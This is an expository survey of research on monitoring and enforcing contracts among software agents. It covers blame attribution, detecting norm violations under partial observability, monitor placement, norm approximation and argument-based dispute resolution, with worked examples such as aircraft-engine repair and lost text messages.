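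Suppose the price is 100 and the fine for not paying is 20. If the buyer's notice counts as payment, the buyer can send the notice and keep the 100. If the supplier's report of receipt counts instead, the supplier can take the 100, withhold the report and collect the fine of 20 as well.

The parties could agree that only money in the supplier's account counts as payment. That makes a false notice from the buyer useless, but if the supplier reports the deposits, it can still hide one. So the parties also need to agree on whose report the monitor will accept. The supplier's bank is an obvious choice, because it sees the deposit and normally has no stake in the fine.

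The transition network includes both agreements. Each condition on an arrow specifies a message and the observer who must send it, and the monitor ignores the same message from anyone else. The norm stays in its current state until the bank reports a deposit, no matter how many notices the buyer sends.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the bank. The monitor uses Fornara and Colombetti's assumption that an unrecorded event did not happen, so even a buyer that pays on time needs the bank's message to get through. Modgil and colleagues suggest making observers subject to norms and monitoring them too.

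A contract can easily name the wrong source of evidence, as Modgil and colleagues' own prototype shows. In one test, a service site has to repair an aircraft engine within seven days, and the site's message that it has finished counts as fulfilment. The site could send the message without touching the engine. Modgil and colleagues themselves call this choice "unwise". It is also harder to correct than the payment example, because no bank would have a record of the repair and somebody would have to inspect the engine.

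### The aircraft-maintenance case

The repair contract comes from the same industry as Miles and colleagues' example, in which a manufacturer must keep an airline supplied with working engines. Such manufacturers subcontract repairs to service sites at airports, and these sites order parts from suppliers. A late part can therefore put several companies in breach, one after another.

In *Monitoring and Explanation of Contract Execution*, Meneguzzi, Modgil and colleagues applied the monitor to a simplified version of this supply chain. They based the simplified version on Aerogility, an aircraft maintenance simulator built by the company Lost Wax. The repairs, orders and breaches were all simulated.

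The monitor tracked four norms for a service site. The site had to repair an engine within seven days of a request. It was allowed to order parts from supplier 1 or supplier 2 but not from supplier 3, because airlines may restrict where their engine parts come from.

In one scenario, the site receives a repair request and asks the permitted suppliers for bids. It chooses supplier 1, whose promised delivery date leaves enough time for the repair. The part arrives late, and on day 8 the monitor reports a breach. Its explanation gives three facts: a repair request arrived, the site ordered a part from supplier 1, and nobody reported a repair before the deadline. It omits supplier 1's promised delivery date, so a reader cannot tell whether the site chose badly or the supplier missed that date.

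The contract had no norms about bids or part deliveries, so the monitor had not collected reports of them. Meneguzzi and colleagues added further networks, which they called explanation networks, for these events. These networks are formally permissions, so no agent can violate them, and they exist only to make the monitor gather more evidence.

The monitor then links any two networks that share an event. The repair request leads to the site's inquiry about parts, then to supplier 1's answer, and then to the order. The order starts a network that checks whether the supplier delivers on the promised date, and the supplier misses that date. To find out whether the supplier or its shipping company caused the delay, the user can add networks for shipping.

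A user has to add these networks before the events happen. Meneguzzi and colleagues could add them and rerun the simulation, but in a live market the first breach of each kind would remain only partly explained. The links also show that events are connected but do not prove that one caused another. Suppose the part arrived two days late, but the site had no free mechanic until day 10. The chain would still lead to supplier 1, even though the repair would have been late anyway. Miles and colleagues' test for excuses has the same weakness.

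The other scenario exposed a fault in the contract itself. Supplier 1 could not deliver in time, supplier 2 had no stock, and the contract banned supplier 3. The site obeyed the ban and missed the deadline. A designer could see from the monitor's explanation that the ban had made the deadline impossible to meet, and could relax the ban for cases where no permitted supplier can deliver. In the revised scenario, supplier 3 provided the part and the site returned the engine on time.

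The revision could work against the airline, which presumably has a reason for restricting its suppliers but is not a party to the contract between the manufacturer and the site. A site that prefers supplier 3, perhaps for its lower price, could also benefit from falsely claiming that the other two had no stock, so someone would have to check the claim before the exception applied.

The researchers wrote both scenarios, knew the cause of each failure and let the monitor see every event. The case therefore shows that linked networks can present a cause clearly, but it does not measure how often they would find an unknown one. The framework also detects breaches only after they occur. Modgil and colleagues proposed adding "danger states", which could warn, for example, that the repair might be late after a supplier's refusal, but left this for future work.

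### Blame when two agents must cooperate

Sometimes the other party to the contract causes the failure. A courier may arrive with a package and find that the customer won't open the door. A monitor that checks only for completed deliveries would find the courier in breach.

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) handles this by recording what each agent attempts as well as what succeeds. In its two-agent model, an action succeeds at a given step only if both agents attempt it, where "attempting" can mean letting the other agent go ahead. The courier attempts delivery by bringing the package, and the customer by opening the door.

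Blame then depends on the type of norm and on who attempted the action. The table gives the rules for a norm that applies to agent A, where B is the other agent.

| Norm on A | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | A does not attempt the action | A is to blame |
| Obligation | A attempts it and B does not | B is to blame |
| Prohibition | Both attempt it, so it succeeds | A is to blame |
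| Prohibition | A attempts it and B does not | No breach |
| Permission | A attempts it and B does not | B is to blame |

If A has an obligation and neither agent attempts the action, A alone is to blame. A's failure has already made success impossible, so B no longer has to cooperate. A permission is a right that B must respect, whereas in the aircraft study it was only an option open to the site. The rule for prohibitions is lenient, because an agent that tries to do something forbidden and fails has not broken the contract.

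In the main example, two robots have to lift packages together. When robot 0 detects a package, it must lift it, and the contract allows a second attempt if the first one fails. If robot 0 tries twice and robot 1 does not help either time, robot 1 is to blame. But if robot 0 gives up after the first refusal, robot 0 is to blame, even if robot 1 would have refused again.

Under these rules, a trader would have to keep offering delivery to a customer that had already refused it, and would pay for each wasted trip. A contract could avoid this by releasing the trader after one refusal.

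Both agents can also be to blame at once. Suppose A owes B a package and a signature. If A never brings the package and B refuses to let A sign, each has caused a separate failure.

A contract that both requires and forbids the same action will be broken whatever the agents do, so neither is to blame. Kharraz and colleagues therefore check whether any next step would avoid breaching either clause. If no such step exists, the clauses conflict and neither agent is blamed.

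The supplier ban in the aircraft case would not count as a conflict under this test. The ban and the seven-day deadline are compatible as written, and clashed only because of what the suppliers had in stock. A model of just the manufacturer and the site would omit the suppliers. It would show that the site never attempted to hand over a repaired engine, and the breach would be attributed to the site.

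Kharraz and colleagues also give each agent a "mistake score", which counts the failures it caused, including those the agents later repaired. If robot 0 misses the first lift and both robots lift on the second attempt, they have satisfied the contract, but robot 0 has a score of 1. The score thus distinguishes an agent that complies at once from one that habitually needs a second chance. It gives every failure the same weight, so a late news update counts as much as a missing aircraft engine.

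Given a complete description of how each agent behaves, a program can use the same rules before anyone signs to check whether either agent could ever be to blame for a breach. But agents with rival owners are unlikely to disclose their programs, so in a market the rules would mostly have to be applied to records of past behaviour.

### Longer chains and real deadlines

The two-agent limit matters most in a supply chain, where a failure can begin several contracts away. One way around it is to apply the method to each contract separately. With the late part, the site is to blame under its contract with the manufacturer, and supplier 1 under its contract with the site. The site can then pay the manufacturer and claim from supplier 1, as the manager of Lucy's package would claim from a news provider.

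But the two contracts may set different penalties, so the party that caused a delay may not bear the whole loss. To use invented figures again, if the site owes the manufacturer 100 for a late engine and the supplier owes the site only 20 for a late part, the site loses 80 because of a delay it did not cause. It could have protected itself by negotiating a larger penalty from the supplier or charging more for the repair.

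Basile, Degano and Ferrari (2016), in *Automata for Specifying and Orchestrating Service Contracts*, combine the contracts of several parties and check whether every party's requests can be satisfied. If not, their method identifies the parties that could cause a breach. The check takes place before the services run, so it does not identify who caused an actual breach.

Kharraz and colleagues also assume that the agents act in matching steps, but a courier may call on Monday and the customer may open the door on Tuesday. In the timed contract automata of *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (2024), each record contains a party, the action it attempted and the time on a shared clock, so a contract can set deadlines in real time. A contract can also specify whether a norm continues or lapses when the contract moves to a new stage. For example, a duty to pay for delivered goods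 should continue, while a duty to keep a delivery slot open can lapse once the delivery is over.

The blame rules consider only what caused a failure, not intention. A robot with a flat battery therefore gets the same blame as one that left for a better offer. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to compensate the injured party, but a future partner would want to know which had happened.

The rules also require a reliable record of attempts, which is harder to obtain than a record of results. A successful delivery usually leaves both parties with evidence, such as a receipt and the goods. After a failed delivery, the courier may claim to have called at the door while the customer insists that nobody came, and there may have been no observer.

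## Finding breaches when some actions go unseen

The monitors in the aircraft study received every report they needed, so they could treat an unreported action as one that did not happen. When the record has gaps, that rule counts a required action that went unseen as a breach and a forbidden one that went unseen as compliance. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, by Natalia Criado and Jose Such, adds a third status, "unknown", and then tries to infer the missing actions.

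### What a gap leaves open

Suppose that today a service site must send the airline a safety report and must not order parts from supplier 3. The monitor has a possibly incomplete log of the site's messages.

| Norm | Log shows the act | Incomplete log does not show it | Complete log does not show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must send a report | Fulfilled | Unknown | Violated |
| Must not order from supplier 3 | Violated | Unknown | Fulfilled |

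If the report appears in the log, the site has complied, whatever messages are missing. If it does not appear, it may be among the missing messages. One entry can prove that an act happened, but only a complete record can prove that it did not. A monitor with partial knowledge can therefore establish that an agent fulfilled an obligation or violated a prohibition, but not that it violated an obligation or fulfilled a prohibition.

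This is a problem for a market like CONOISE-G, because a provider that leaves for a better offer usually breaks its contract by failing to do something.

In the model that Criado and Such use, time moves in steps and each agent performs one action per step. If *Act* is the set of actions the monitor knows about in a step and *Ag* is the set of agents, an obligation to perform action *a* has this status:

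$$\begin{cases} \text{fulfilled} & \text{if } a \in Act \\ \text{violated} & \text{if } a \notin Act \text{ and } |Act| = |Ag| \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a prohibition, "fulfilled" and "violated" are swapped. The condition |*Act*| = |*Ag*| requires the monitor to know what every agent did, which is stricter than necessary when a norm binds only one agent. If the monitor sees the site spend the step repairing an engine, it can infer that the site sent no report in that step, whatever the other agents did.

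To find a violation, the monitor needs a deadline and a record that is complete up to that deadline. Without a deadline, the site could always send the report later, so even a complete log would never show a violation. If the record is incomplete, the missing messages may include a report that the site sent on time.

The record only has to be complete for the act in question. A monitor with a bank's full list of deposits over seven days can tell whether a buyer paid in that time, even if it sees nothing else. Under Modgil and colleagues' rule, the parties agree that only the bank's report counts as payment, which makes the bank's reports a complete record of payments.

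Some failures also leave evidence. Under B's 75% clause for text messages, 26 proven failures in a month of 100 messages establish a breach, whatever happened to the other 74. With 70 proven deliveries, 20 proven failures and 10 messages unaccounted for, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, so the status is unknown. A contract can therefore make a breach provable from an incomplete record by requiring the network to log each failed attempt.

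### Reconstructing an unseen action

A monitor can sometimes infer an unseen action from its effects. Criado and Such compare this with the black market, where the authorities cannot watch the sales but can detect the money laundering that follows. Their method starts from whatever the monitor knows about the world before and after a step. It lists every combination of unseen actions that fits this knowledge, and keeps only the actions that appear in every combination.

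In an invented example, agents P and Q share a store that holds five parts. In each step an agent can take one part, take two, return one or do nothing. The monitor sees P take one part but does not see what Q does.

| Q's possible action | Parts left in the store |
|---|---|
| Return one | 5 |
| Do nothing | 4 |
| Take one | 3 |
| Take two | 2 |

If a count then finds two parts in the store, Q must have taken two. If Q's contract forbids taking more than one at a time, the monitor has found a breach even though nobody saw it.

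Now suppose a cheaper sensor shows only that fewer than four parts remain. Q took either one or two, and the two explanations have no action in common, so the monitor can't establish that Q took too many. But if the contract forbids Q to take anything, both explanations are breaches, and the monitor can establish a breach without determining how many parts Q took. Criado and Such call a violation "identified" when the monitor can determine which action broke the norm, and "discovered" when it can determine only that the agent broke some norm.

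Their example shows how a later observation can reveal an earlier action. Three robots serve six offices, and no robot may move into an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Cameras cover some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office *a*, robot 2 in *d* and robot 3 in *e*. In the first step, a camera films robot 1 moving from *a* to *b*, while the other two move unobserved.

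In the second step, a camera films robot 3 leaving *a*. Robot 3 must therefore have entered *a* during the first step, and robot 1 was in *a* when that step began. Robot 2 could have gone only to *a* or *e*, both occupied. A monitor using only the films would find no breach in the first step, but one that also reconstructs the unseen moves identifies a breach by robot 3 and discovers one by robot 2.

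The finding against robot 2 depends on the absence of an option to stand still, which Criado and Such left out to keep the example simple. If robots could stand still, robot 2 might have stayed in *d*, and the monitor could not have concluded that it broke a norm. As the example stands, robot 2 had no way to comply. Criado and Such point out that their monitor detects violations but does not decide who is responsible for them. When an agent could only have done forbidden things, the norms may be badly designed, or the agent may have put itself in that position. They suggest that if the monitor can't tell which of several norms an agent broke, a system with a presumption of innocence should assume it was the least important one.

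Criado and Such designed the method never to report a violation that did not occur, but this guarantee holds only if the monitor has a complete list of what each agent can do, every action has a fixed effect, and nothing except the agents' actions changes the state. If a passing visitor took two parts from the store, the monitor would wrongly report Q. The first condition fails in a market, where nobody has a complete list of what a rival's program can do. The method also treats every observation as true, so a false observation can lead it to report an innocent agent.

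### Exhaustive and approximate search

Listing every combination soon becomes impractical. If ten unseen agents could each have done any of four things, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations to check. Criado and Such therefore offer an approximate algorithm that considers each agent separately, which in this case means checking 40 actions. When only one action fits an agent, the algorithm adds that action's effects to what it knows and checks the remaining agents again. In the worst case, its running time is proportional to

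$$|Ag|^2 \times |D| \times I$$

where |*D*| is the number of types of action and *I* is the largest number of ways to fill in the details of one type, such as which office a robot leaves and which it enters.

The approximate algorithm is less precise because it does not account for how the actions of different agents depend on one another. Suppose two robots can lift a package only if both lift at once. The exhaustive search rejects every explanation in which just one of them lifts. The approximate algorithm tests each action only against the states before and after, so it may keep "lift" on one robot's list when the other robot cannot have been lifting. Longer lists leave more cases undecided, but they do not lead to false accusations.

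As published, the approximate algorithm has one advantage over the exhaustive version because it checks whether every action on an agent's list is a breach. Without this check, the exhaustive version would catch robot 3 but not robot 2 in the office example. A designer could easily add the check to the exhaustive version.

### How many breaches reconstruction finds

Criado and Such tested both algorithms in simulated office buildings. They generated the corridors and cameras at random, and each robot chose a random move at each of 100 steps. They ran 100 simulations for each experiment. The large buildings had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The exhaustive search could not handle most of them, so they also used small buildings with at most ten offices and five robots. They compared both algorithms with an ordinary monitor, which counted only the breaches it could establish from the filmed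 moves.

The table shows the percentage of breaches that each monitor detected. For the approximate algorithm, the brackets give identified plus discovered breaches.

| Corridors with cameras | Large: ordinary | Large: approximate | Small: ordinary | Small: exhaustive | Small: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 23 (14 + 9) | 16 | 32 | 38 (32 + 6) |
| 40% | 31 | 52 (40 + 12) | 32 | 68 | 72 (67 + 5) |
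| 60% | 55 | 81 (71 + 10) | 56 | 88 | 91 (88 + 3) |
| 80% | 78 | 95 (91 + 4) | 76 | 99 | 99 (99 + 0) |

With cameras on 40% of the corridors in a large building, reconstruction raised detection from 31% to 52% without new equipment. No monitor found any breaches without cameras. In the small buildings, the approximate algorithm found almost exactly as many breaches as the exhaustive one, and surpassed it only because of the extra check. The setting suited the approximate algorithm because there was only one prohibition and no robot's move depended on another's.

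The gain also depended heavily on how many choices the robots had. In another experiment on large buildings, Criado and Such varied the number of corridors and chose the camera coverage at random. With the fewest corridors, about one exit per office, the approximate algorithm identified 98% of breaches and the ordinary monitor 51%. With a corridor between every pair of offices, the approximate algorithm found 56% (49% identified and 7% discovered) and the ordinary monitor 42%. A provider in a service market is more like a robot in the building with the most corridors, since it can usually use its capacity in many different ways.

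They then generated random worlds with up to 50 types of action, a mixture of obligations and prohibitions, and actions that depended on one another. In groups of up to five agents, with a 40% chance of observing each action, the ordinary monitor detected 32% of violations, the approximate algorithm 45% and the exhaustive search 56%. The exhaustive search did clearly better here because it could reason about several agents together.

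All three monitors looked better in these worlds than they otherwise would have because they could always see when an agent did nothing, even if they could observe no other action. If every agent was idle in a step, the monitor had a complete record of that step and could establish that an agent had violated an obligation. This is why the ordinary monitor found 20% of violations in the small groups even when the chance of observing an action was zero. A policing agent could not count on this signal, since a provider that has abandoned a customer may look busy with other work.

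More importantly, the simulated agents acted at random and did not try to hide their breaches. An agent that knew where the cameras were could commit breaches only in unwatched corridors and choose moves that had an innocent explanation. Detection rates would probably be lower against agents that break contracts for profit, but the experiments did not test this.

### Which norms a set of sensors can monitor

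The designer of a market can also ask in advance whether the available sensors are good enough for a given norm. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an exact way to answer. They call a complete history of the system a run, and treat a norm as the set *N* of all runs that comply with it. They describe a monitor by what it cannot tell apart: if the true run is *r*, then *m*(*r*) is the set of runs that the monitor considers possible. As long as *m*(*r*) contains at least one run, the monitor's result is

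$$\begin{cases} \text{violation} & \text{if no run in } m(r) \text{ is in } N \\ \text{compliance} & \text{if every run in } m(r) \text{ is in } N \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A monitor is *sound* for a norm if it reports only real violations, and *complete* if it reports every real violation. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor *sufficient* if it is both.

A monitor is sound if every violation it reports really happened. This is easy to achieve if the true run is always among the runs the monitor treats as possible, and it reports a violation only when all of those runs are violations. A noisy camera can break this guarantee by recording an event that never took place. Completeness, which means detecting every violation, is harder because the monitor must be able to distinguish every violating run from every compliant one.

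One of their examples requires exactly one of two facts to be true. Suppose exactly one of two backup providers, P and Q, must be on duty tonight. A sensor on P alone can't show whether the agents complied, because that also depends on whether Q is on duty. The same is true of a sensor on Q alone. Together, the two sensors distinguish all four cases, so the combined monitor is sufficient.

The monitor has to keep the two readings separate. An alarm that sounds only when both providers are on duty would catch that breach, but when it is silent, there could be one provider on duty or none. In general, *k* monitors with yes-or-no outputs can divide the runs into at most 2ᵏ groups, and they are sufficient only if no group contains both compliant runs and violations.

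Bulling and colleagues also give the example of two cars approaching a single-lane stretch of road from opposite ends. The cars must never be in the narrow part together, and if both are waiting, the car from the right must go first. They combine three monitors, each of which checks one thing when the left-hand car drives in: whether the other car stayed waiting, whether it was already in the narrow part and stayed there, or whether it drove in at the same time. Together the monitors catch every violation, though none of them does so alone.

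This approach leaves the norm unchanged but requires monitoring equipment and a model of everything the agents could do. Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of monitors is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, so the running time of known algorithms can grow exponentially with the size of the model. In a market, a provider may also refuse to let anyone put a sensor on its network.

Their analysis leaves out what monitors cost. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi study which monitors to deploy on a limited budget, given what each one can see, what it costs and which norms need checking. The example of the two backup providers shows why this is difficult. A buyer that rated each sensor separately would find both worthless and buy neither, although together they would catch every breach.

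In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado describes a monitor that selects which sensors to deploy and then reasons from the incomplete information they provide to check compliance. In random simulations and benchmark tests, it detected more violations and fulfilments than other methods fast enough to use, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that are too slow in practice.

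### Replacing a norm that nobody can monitor

When better sensors are impossible or too expensive, the designer can change the norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, show how to replace a norm with one that the existing sensors can monitor perfectly. They require that anyone who violates the new norm also violates the original, so that no agent is sanctioned undeservedly. Among these norms, they choose the one that misses the fewest violations of the original.

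Their example is a speed limit of 60 mph on a stretch of road where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish a car at 70 from one at 60. The best replacement for the limit is a ban on going faster than 70, which catches every car at 80, misses every car at 70 and never penalizes a car at 60. If the camera recorded only that a car was present, the best replacement would forbid nothing.

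The general method works on norms with three parts: a condition *c* that activates the norm, an act *φ*, and a deadline *d*. The sensors answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, and situations with the same answers fall into one group. For any description *x*, let *x*⁻ cover the groups that lie entirely inside *x*, and let *x*⁺ cover the groups that overlap *x* at all. So *x*⁻ holds only when the monitor is sure that *x* is true, and *x*⁺ holds whenever *x* might be true. The replacements for an obligation O and a prohibition P are

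$$(c,\, O(\varphi),\, d) \;\rightarrow\; (c^-,\, O(\varphi^+),\, d^-)$$

$$(c,\, P(\varphi),\, d) \;\rightarrow\; (c^-,\, P(\varphi^-),\, d^+)$$

Each change resolves uncertainty in the agent's favour. Both norms start only when the monitor can confirm that the condition holds. An agent satisfies the new obligation by doing anything that might be the required act, and counts as missing the deadline only when the monitor can confirm that it has passed. The new prohibition covers only acts that are certainly forbidden, and ends as soon as the deadline might have arrived.

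Suppose the monitor can see whether N's server sent a news update but not whether Lucy's handheld received it. An update can't arrive unless N sends it, so "sent" is a broader description that the monitor can check. The method therefore replaces N's duty to deliver the update within five minutes with a duty to send it within five minutes. The monitor can now catch N when it sends nothing, but it will miss an update that gets lost on the way, including one that N deliberately sent to a dead address.

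Alechina and colleagues give a similar example from universities. A program can't easily judge whether a lecturer has given a student proper feedback, but it can check that the feedback message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. A lecturer who knows this could pass the check by pasting the same paragraph for every student.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But drivers who learn that the camera won't catch them at 70 have less reason to keep to 60. Although the replacement norm catches as many speeders as any norm could with the same camera without penalizing innocent drivers, more speeders may escape once it is public.

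The method also takes the sensors as given. On a long motorway, a few accurate cameras would in effect ban speeding only near them, while many cheap ones would enforce a less precise limit over more of the road. Alechina and colleagues describe this choice, but their method finds the best norm for each set of cameras and doesn't choose between the sets. The computation it needs can also grow exponentially with the size of the norms and the number of questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions already allow more than a million groups. Alechina and colleagues show that no method is likely to avoid this growth, because the problem is at least as hard as a problem in logic whose answers are thought to be exponentially long in some cases.

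Criado and Such object that a market such as eBay or Amazon cannot rewrite trading law to fit what it can monitor. Two parties drafting their own contract have more freedom, and the customer may accept "sent within five minutes" in return for a lower price. The parties could also keep the original duty and use the replacement only for automatic penalties. N would then pay at once if it sent nothing, and M could still complain about a lost update if it had other evidence.

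Inference and a weaker norm do little to settle the dispute over the text message that never reached C. A may not have sent it, B's network may have lost it, or C's phone may have had no free memory. All three explanations fit, so the policing agent can infer only that the message did not arrive. A weaker clause requiring B only to forward messages would excuse B if the phone was full, but the agent still could not tell whether B had forwarded this one. It needs another fact, such as an entry in B's network log or a record of the phone's memory.

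## Investigating a complaint and paying for proof

The 2004 design by Oren and colleagues lets the policing agent look for missing evidence by questioning the parties and approaching outsiders. Two years later the same group put a price on each piece of evidence. Proving a claim may then cost an injured party more than the claim is worth.

### From complaint to ruling

An investigation in the 2004 design runs as follows:

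1. One party complains to the policing agent that another has broken a contract.
2. The policing agent reads the contract to check that the accused party owes the duty in question.
3. It opens a dialogue with both parties by claiming that the accused is in breach.
4. The parties present evidence and attack each other's. The policing agent questions them, asks for logs and contacts other agents that may know something.
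5. Where a point remains in dispute, the policing agent decides which party has to prove it.
6. When nobody has anything to add, it weighs the arguments and rules on guilt.

The fourth step can go several levels deep because, as Patel and colleagues point out, each piece of evidence may have further evidence for or against it. A log may support a complaint, a statement may cast doubt on the log, and a witness may cast doubt on the statement.

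The test market still had full observability and no working sanctions, so Oren and colleagues illustrated this design with an invented dispute.

### The rules of the conversation

The dialogue in steps 3 to 6 is a dialogue game, a conversation in which each statement counts as a move. The rules must define the language for the statements, which statements an agent may make at each stage, how the game starts and ends, and how each statement affects the speaker's commitments. A commitment here is a statement that an agent must stand by, not a promise to deliver something. If B says that its network failed, that statement goes on the record of B's commitments, and anyone can hold B to it later.

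Prakken (2008), in *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues*, gives a compact set of permitted moves for a legal dispute:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that give way |
|---|---|---|
| Claim *p* | Ask why *p* | Concede *p* |
| Ask why *p* | Give an argument for *p* | Withdraw *p* |
| Give an argument for *p* | Question a premise, or give a counterargument | Concede a premise or *p* |

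A move stands until somebody attacks it successfully. If the claimant says "you owe me 500" and the defendant asks why, the claim no longer stands until the claimant gives a reason. So one side is always ahead, and Prakken gives the next turn to the side that is behind. His game ends when the judge closes it, whereas Oren and colleagues planned to let theirs run until no agent put forward anything new.

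Such rules determine which moves are legal, but not which legal move would help an agent's case. The agent needs a strategy to choose one, and in 2004 Oren and colleagues mentioned heuristics, planning and theorem proving as possible ways to provide it.

### The lost text message

In the invented dispute, A sent C a text message that never arrived. The policing agent confirms that the contract obliges B, the provider, to carry A's texts to C, and claims that B is in breach. B then tries four defences.

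B first says there is no evidence that A tried to send anything. A produces a log of its texts, and B calls the log a forgery. A suggests asking the other people listed in it, but the policing agent refuses, because A could have added one false entry to a genuine log. A accepts this and argues from the text's content that it had good reason to send it, but no agent in the market can understand what a text means. Finally, A says it had been in conversation with C, who was waiting for a reply. The policing agent asks C, who confirms this, and B concedes that A tried to send the text.

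C's answer is weaker evidence than the concession makes it seem. It shows only that C expected a message, which would also be true if A had forgotten to send one. An agent arguing only to win could have pointed this out.

B then argues that the contract requires only a 75% delivery rate. A replies that earlier messages had also failed, but it had not complained because the rate was still high enough. B also concedes A's point that this failure took the rate below 75%.

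B then blames a network failure beyond its control. The policing agent asks for B's transmission logs and asks other agents whether they had trouble at those times. Few or none did. B objects that they may have been on different networks. The policing agent admits it doesn't know which networks they used, but says it asked enough agents that a few probably shared B's. The inference is reasonable if the sample is large. If each agent had an independent 30% chance of using B's network, the chance that none of ten did so would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. B accepts the point.

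The request for B's logs is harder to justify. The policing agent had dismissed A's log because A could have altered it, and B could have altered its own logs just as easily. The dialogue doesn't record what B's logs contained.

Finally, B claims that C's phone had no free memory and that A had received notice of the failure. The policing agent asks C about the phone, but C is unsure. The policing agent then accuses B of contradicting itself, since B first denied that A had sent anything and now explains why the message did not arrive. B answers that it did not check its logs at first because retrieving them cost money. The policing agent accepts this and rules for B because A has not conclusively proved a breach.

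By then B had conceded that A tried to send the message and that the delivery rate was too low. B's only remaining defence was the excuse about the phone, which was supported mainly by B's own account. B also said that A had been told of the failure. The policing agent could easily have checked this by asking to see the notice A should have received, but it never did.

### Who has to prove what

The ruling depended on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which party loses on a point if nobody proves it. C could not remember whether C's phone had free memory, so A would lose if A had to prove that it did, and B would lose if B had to prove that the phone was full.

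Legal systems often make the claimant prove the breach and the defendant prove any excuse. A would probably have won under that rule. The rule also makes practical sense here because B can look up its network's delivery reports and A cannot. If A has to disprove every excuse, B can choose an excuse that depends on a fact nobody recorded.

But placing the burden on B would expose it to groundless complaints. Suppose retrieving a log costs B 4 and complaining costs A nothing. A could then claim that messages were missing, whether or not they were, and B might pay A 3 each time to drop the complaint. Requiring a small deposit from A, which it would lose if its complaint failed, would make this less attractive.

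Oren and colleagues wanted the policing agent to reason about who should bear the burden of proof and tell the parties. In their example, however, the policing agent never announces who must prove the state of the phone, so A learns of its burden only from the ruling.

Prakken's model separates three burdens that the example combines. The *burden of production* is the duty to offer evidence when someone disputes a statement. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end. The *tactical burden* falls on whichever party would lose if the case stopped now, and it moves back and forth as the argument proceeds. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) distinguishes five types of burden and defines them using four standards of proof.

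In the text-message dispute, a burden of production on B would have required B to produce some evidence that the phone was full, such as an error code from the network. If B had done so, A would have had the tactical burden of answering it. The burden of persuasion would have mattered only if the two sides' evidence was still balanced after that.

Prakken's main example is a claim for 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant admits that the goods arrived and that he did not pay, but denies that there was a valid contract. The plaintiff produces a signed document, and the defendant disputes the signature. The judge rules that the plaintiff must show that the signature is genuine, and the plaintiff compares it with three others known to be the defendant's.

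The defendant then argues that he was insane when he agreed, and produces a court document that declares him so. The plaintiff disputes this document too, but the judge puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff again because the document looks official. The plaintiff has a laboratory report that the document is forged, but the report arrives too late and the judge excludes it. The plaintiff then argues that he could not have known of the insanity because the defendant looked normal. The judge accepts the signature but rejects this argument, since the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, and the plaintiff loses the case.

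A market would face similar choices about its logs. It could presume that a neutral monitoring agent's log is genuine and require anyone who disputes it to prove forgery. It could also require a party that relies on its own log to prove that the log is authentic. These rules would have treated A's and B's logs alike.

### An investigator instead of a judge

While the parties are arguing, Prakken's judge can only allocate a burden of production, rule a move inadmissible, pass, or close the argument. It cannot call a witness or ask for a log. Once the argument closes, the judge can make its own arguments, as it did about the court's register, which neither party had mentioned. But if the plaintiff has withdrawn the claim or the defendant has conceded it, the judge must end the case and cannot change the result.

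Oren and colleagues contrast their policing agent with the judge in Prakken's earlier models, which is also neutral but largely passive and never has to prove anything. The policing agent asks C about the conversation, polls other agents and confronts B about changing its story. Because it makes claims of its own, it may also have to defend them, as it did when B questioned the poll.

They also criticised those models for leaving out how a program would choose its arguments and how the judge would decide who bears the burden. The 2008 model still takes the burden of persuasion as given. Prakken later reconstructed a real Dutch civil case in the model, in *Formalising Ordinary Legal Disputes*, to test how well it suited actual procedure.

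An active investigator can help a party that doesn't know what evidence exists or can't get it. For example, C might ignore questions from A's lawyer but answer the policing agent. But the policing agent then both accuses B and decides whether B is guilty. It should not give a claim extra weight because it made the claim itself, and the 2004 design has no safeguard against that.

The investigator also needs to know when to stop. Asking C one question costs little, but polling the whole market may cost more than the lost message was worth. The 2004 design assigns no cost to the policing agent's own enquiries. In the example, only B's excuse for checking its logs late suggests that evidence costs money.

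### Arguing only while it pays

In 2006 Oren and colleagues made that cost central. In *Argument Based Contract Enforcement*, the parties buy their own evidence and no investigator helps them. They do so with probes, each of which is a paid check of one fact, such as reading a sensor or buying a log. Each agent tries to maximise

$$U = G(K, C) - T$$

where *K* is the set of statements that the dialogue has established, *C* is the set of statements still in conflict, *G* is what that outcome is worth to the agent, and *T* is the total that the agent has spent on probes.

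Agents take turns. On its turn, an agent can state arguments for free, pay for probes, do both, or pass. A bare assertion stands unless another agent contradicts it. If one agent asserts *p* and another asserts the opposite, the two assertions cancel out, along with any conclusion that depends on them. The result of a probe overrides both assertions. The game ends when all the agents pass in succession.

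An agent can block a free claim with a free denial, so the agent that needs the fact has to pay to establish it. The mechanism therefore doesn't have to assign a burden of proof. Oren and colleagues acknowledge that it won't work where sensors conflict, because it treats the result of a probe as final.

The claimant still bears the risk of failure. An earlier version, Oren, Preece and Norman's *A Simple Argumentation Based Contract Enforcement Mechanism*, gives the claimant the same payoff for a draw as for a defeat. If the penalty is 30, the claimant receives 30 if it proves its whole case and nothing otherwise, and the defendant keeps its 30 unless the claimant succeeds. A fact is either established or not, so there is no difference between proof on the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

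The 2006 paper uses the film contract from *Writing a contract that a machine can check* as an example. Under that contract, a first warning for a low frame rate and a second for the wrong film together lead to a penalty of 30. If the frame rate was high enough, the consumer owes the supplier 10. Checking the frame rate costs 7, checking the first warning costs 10, and checking the second costs 27.

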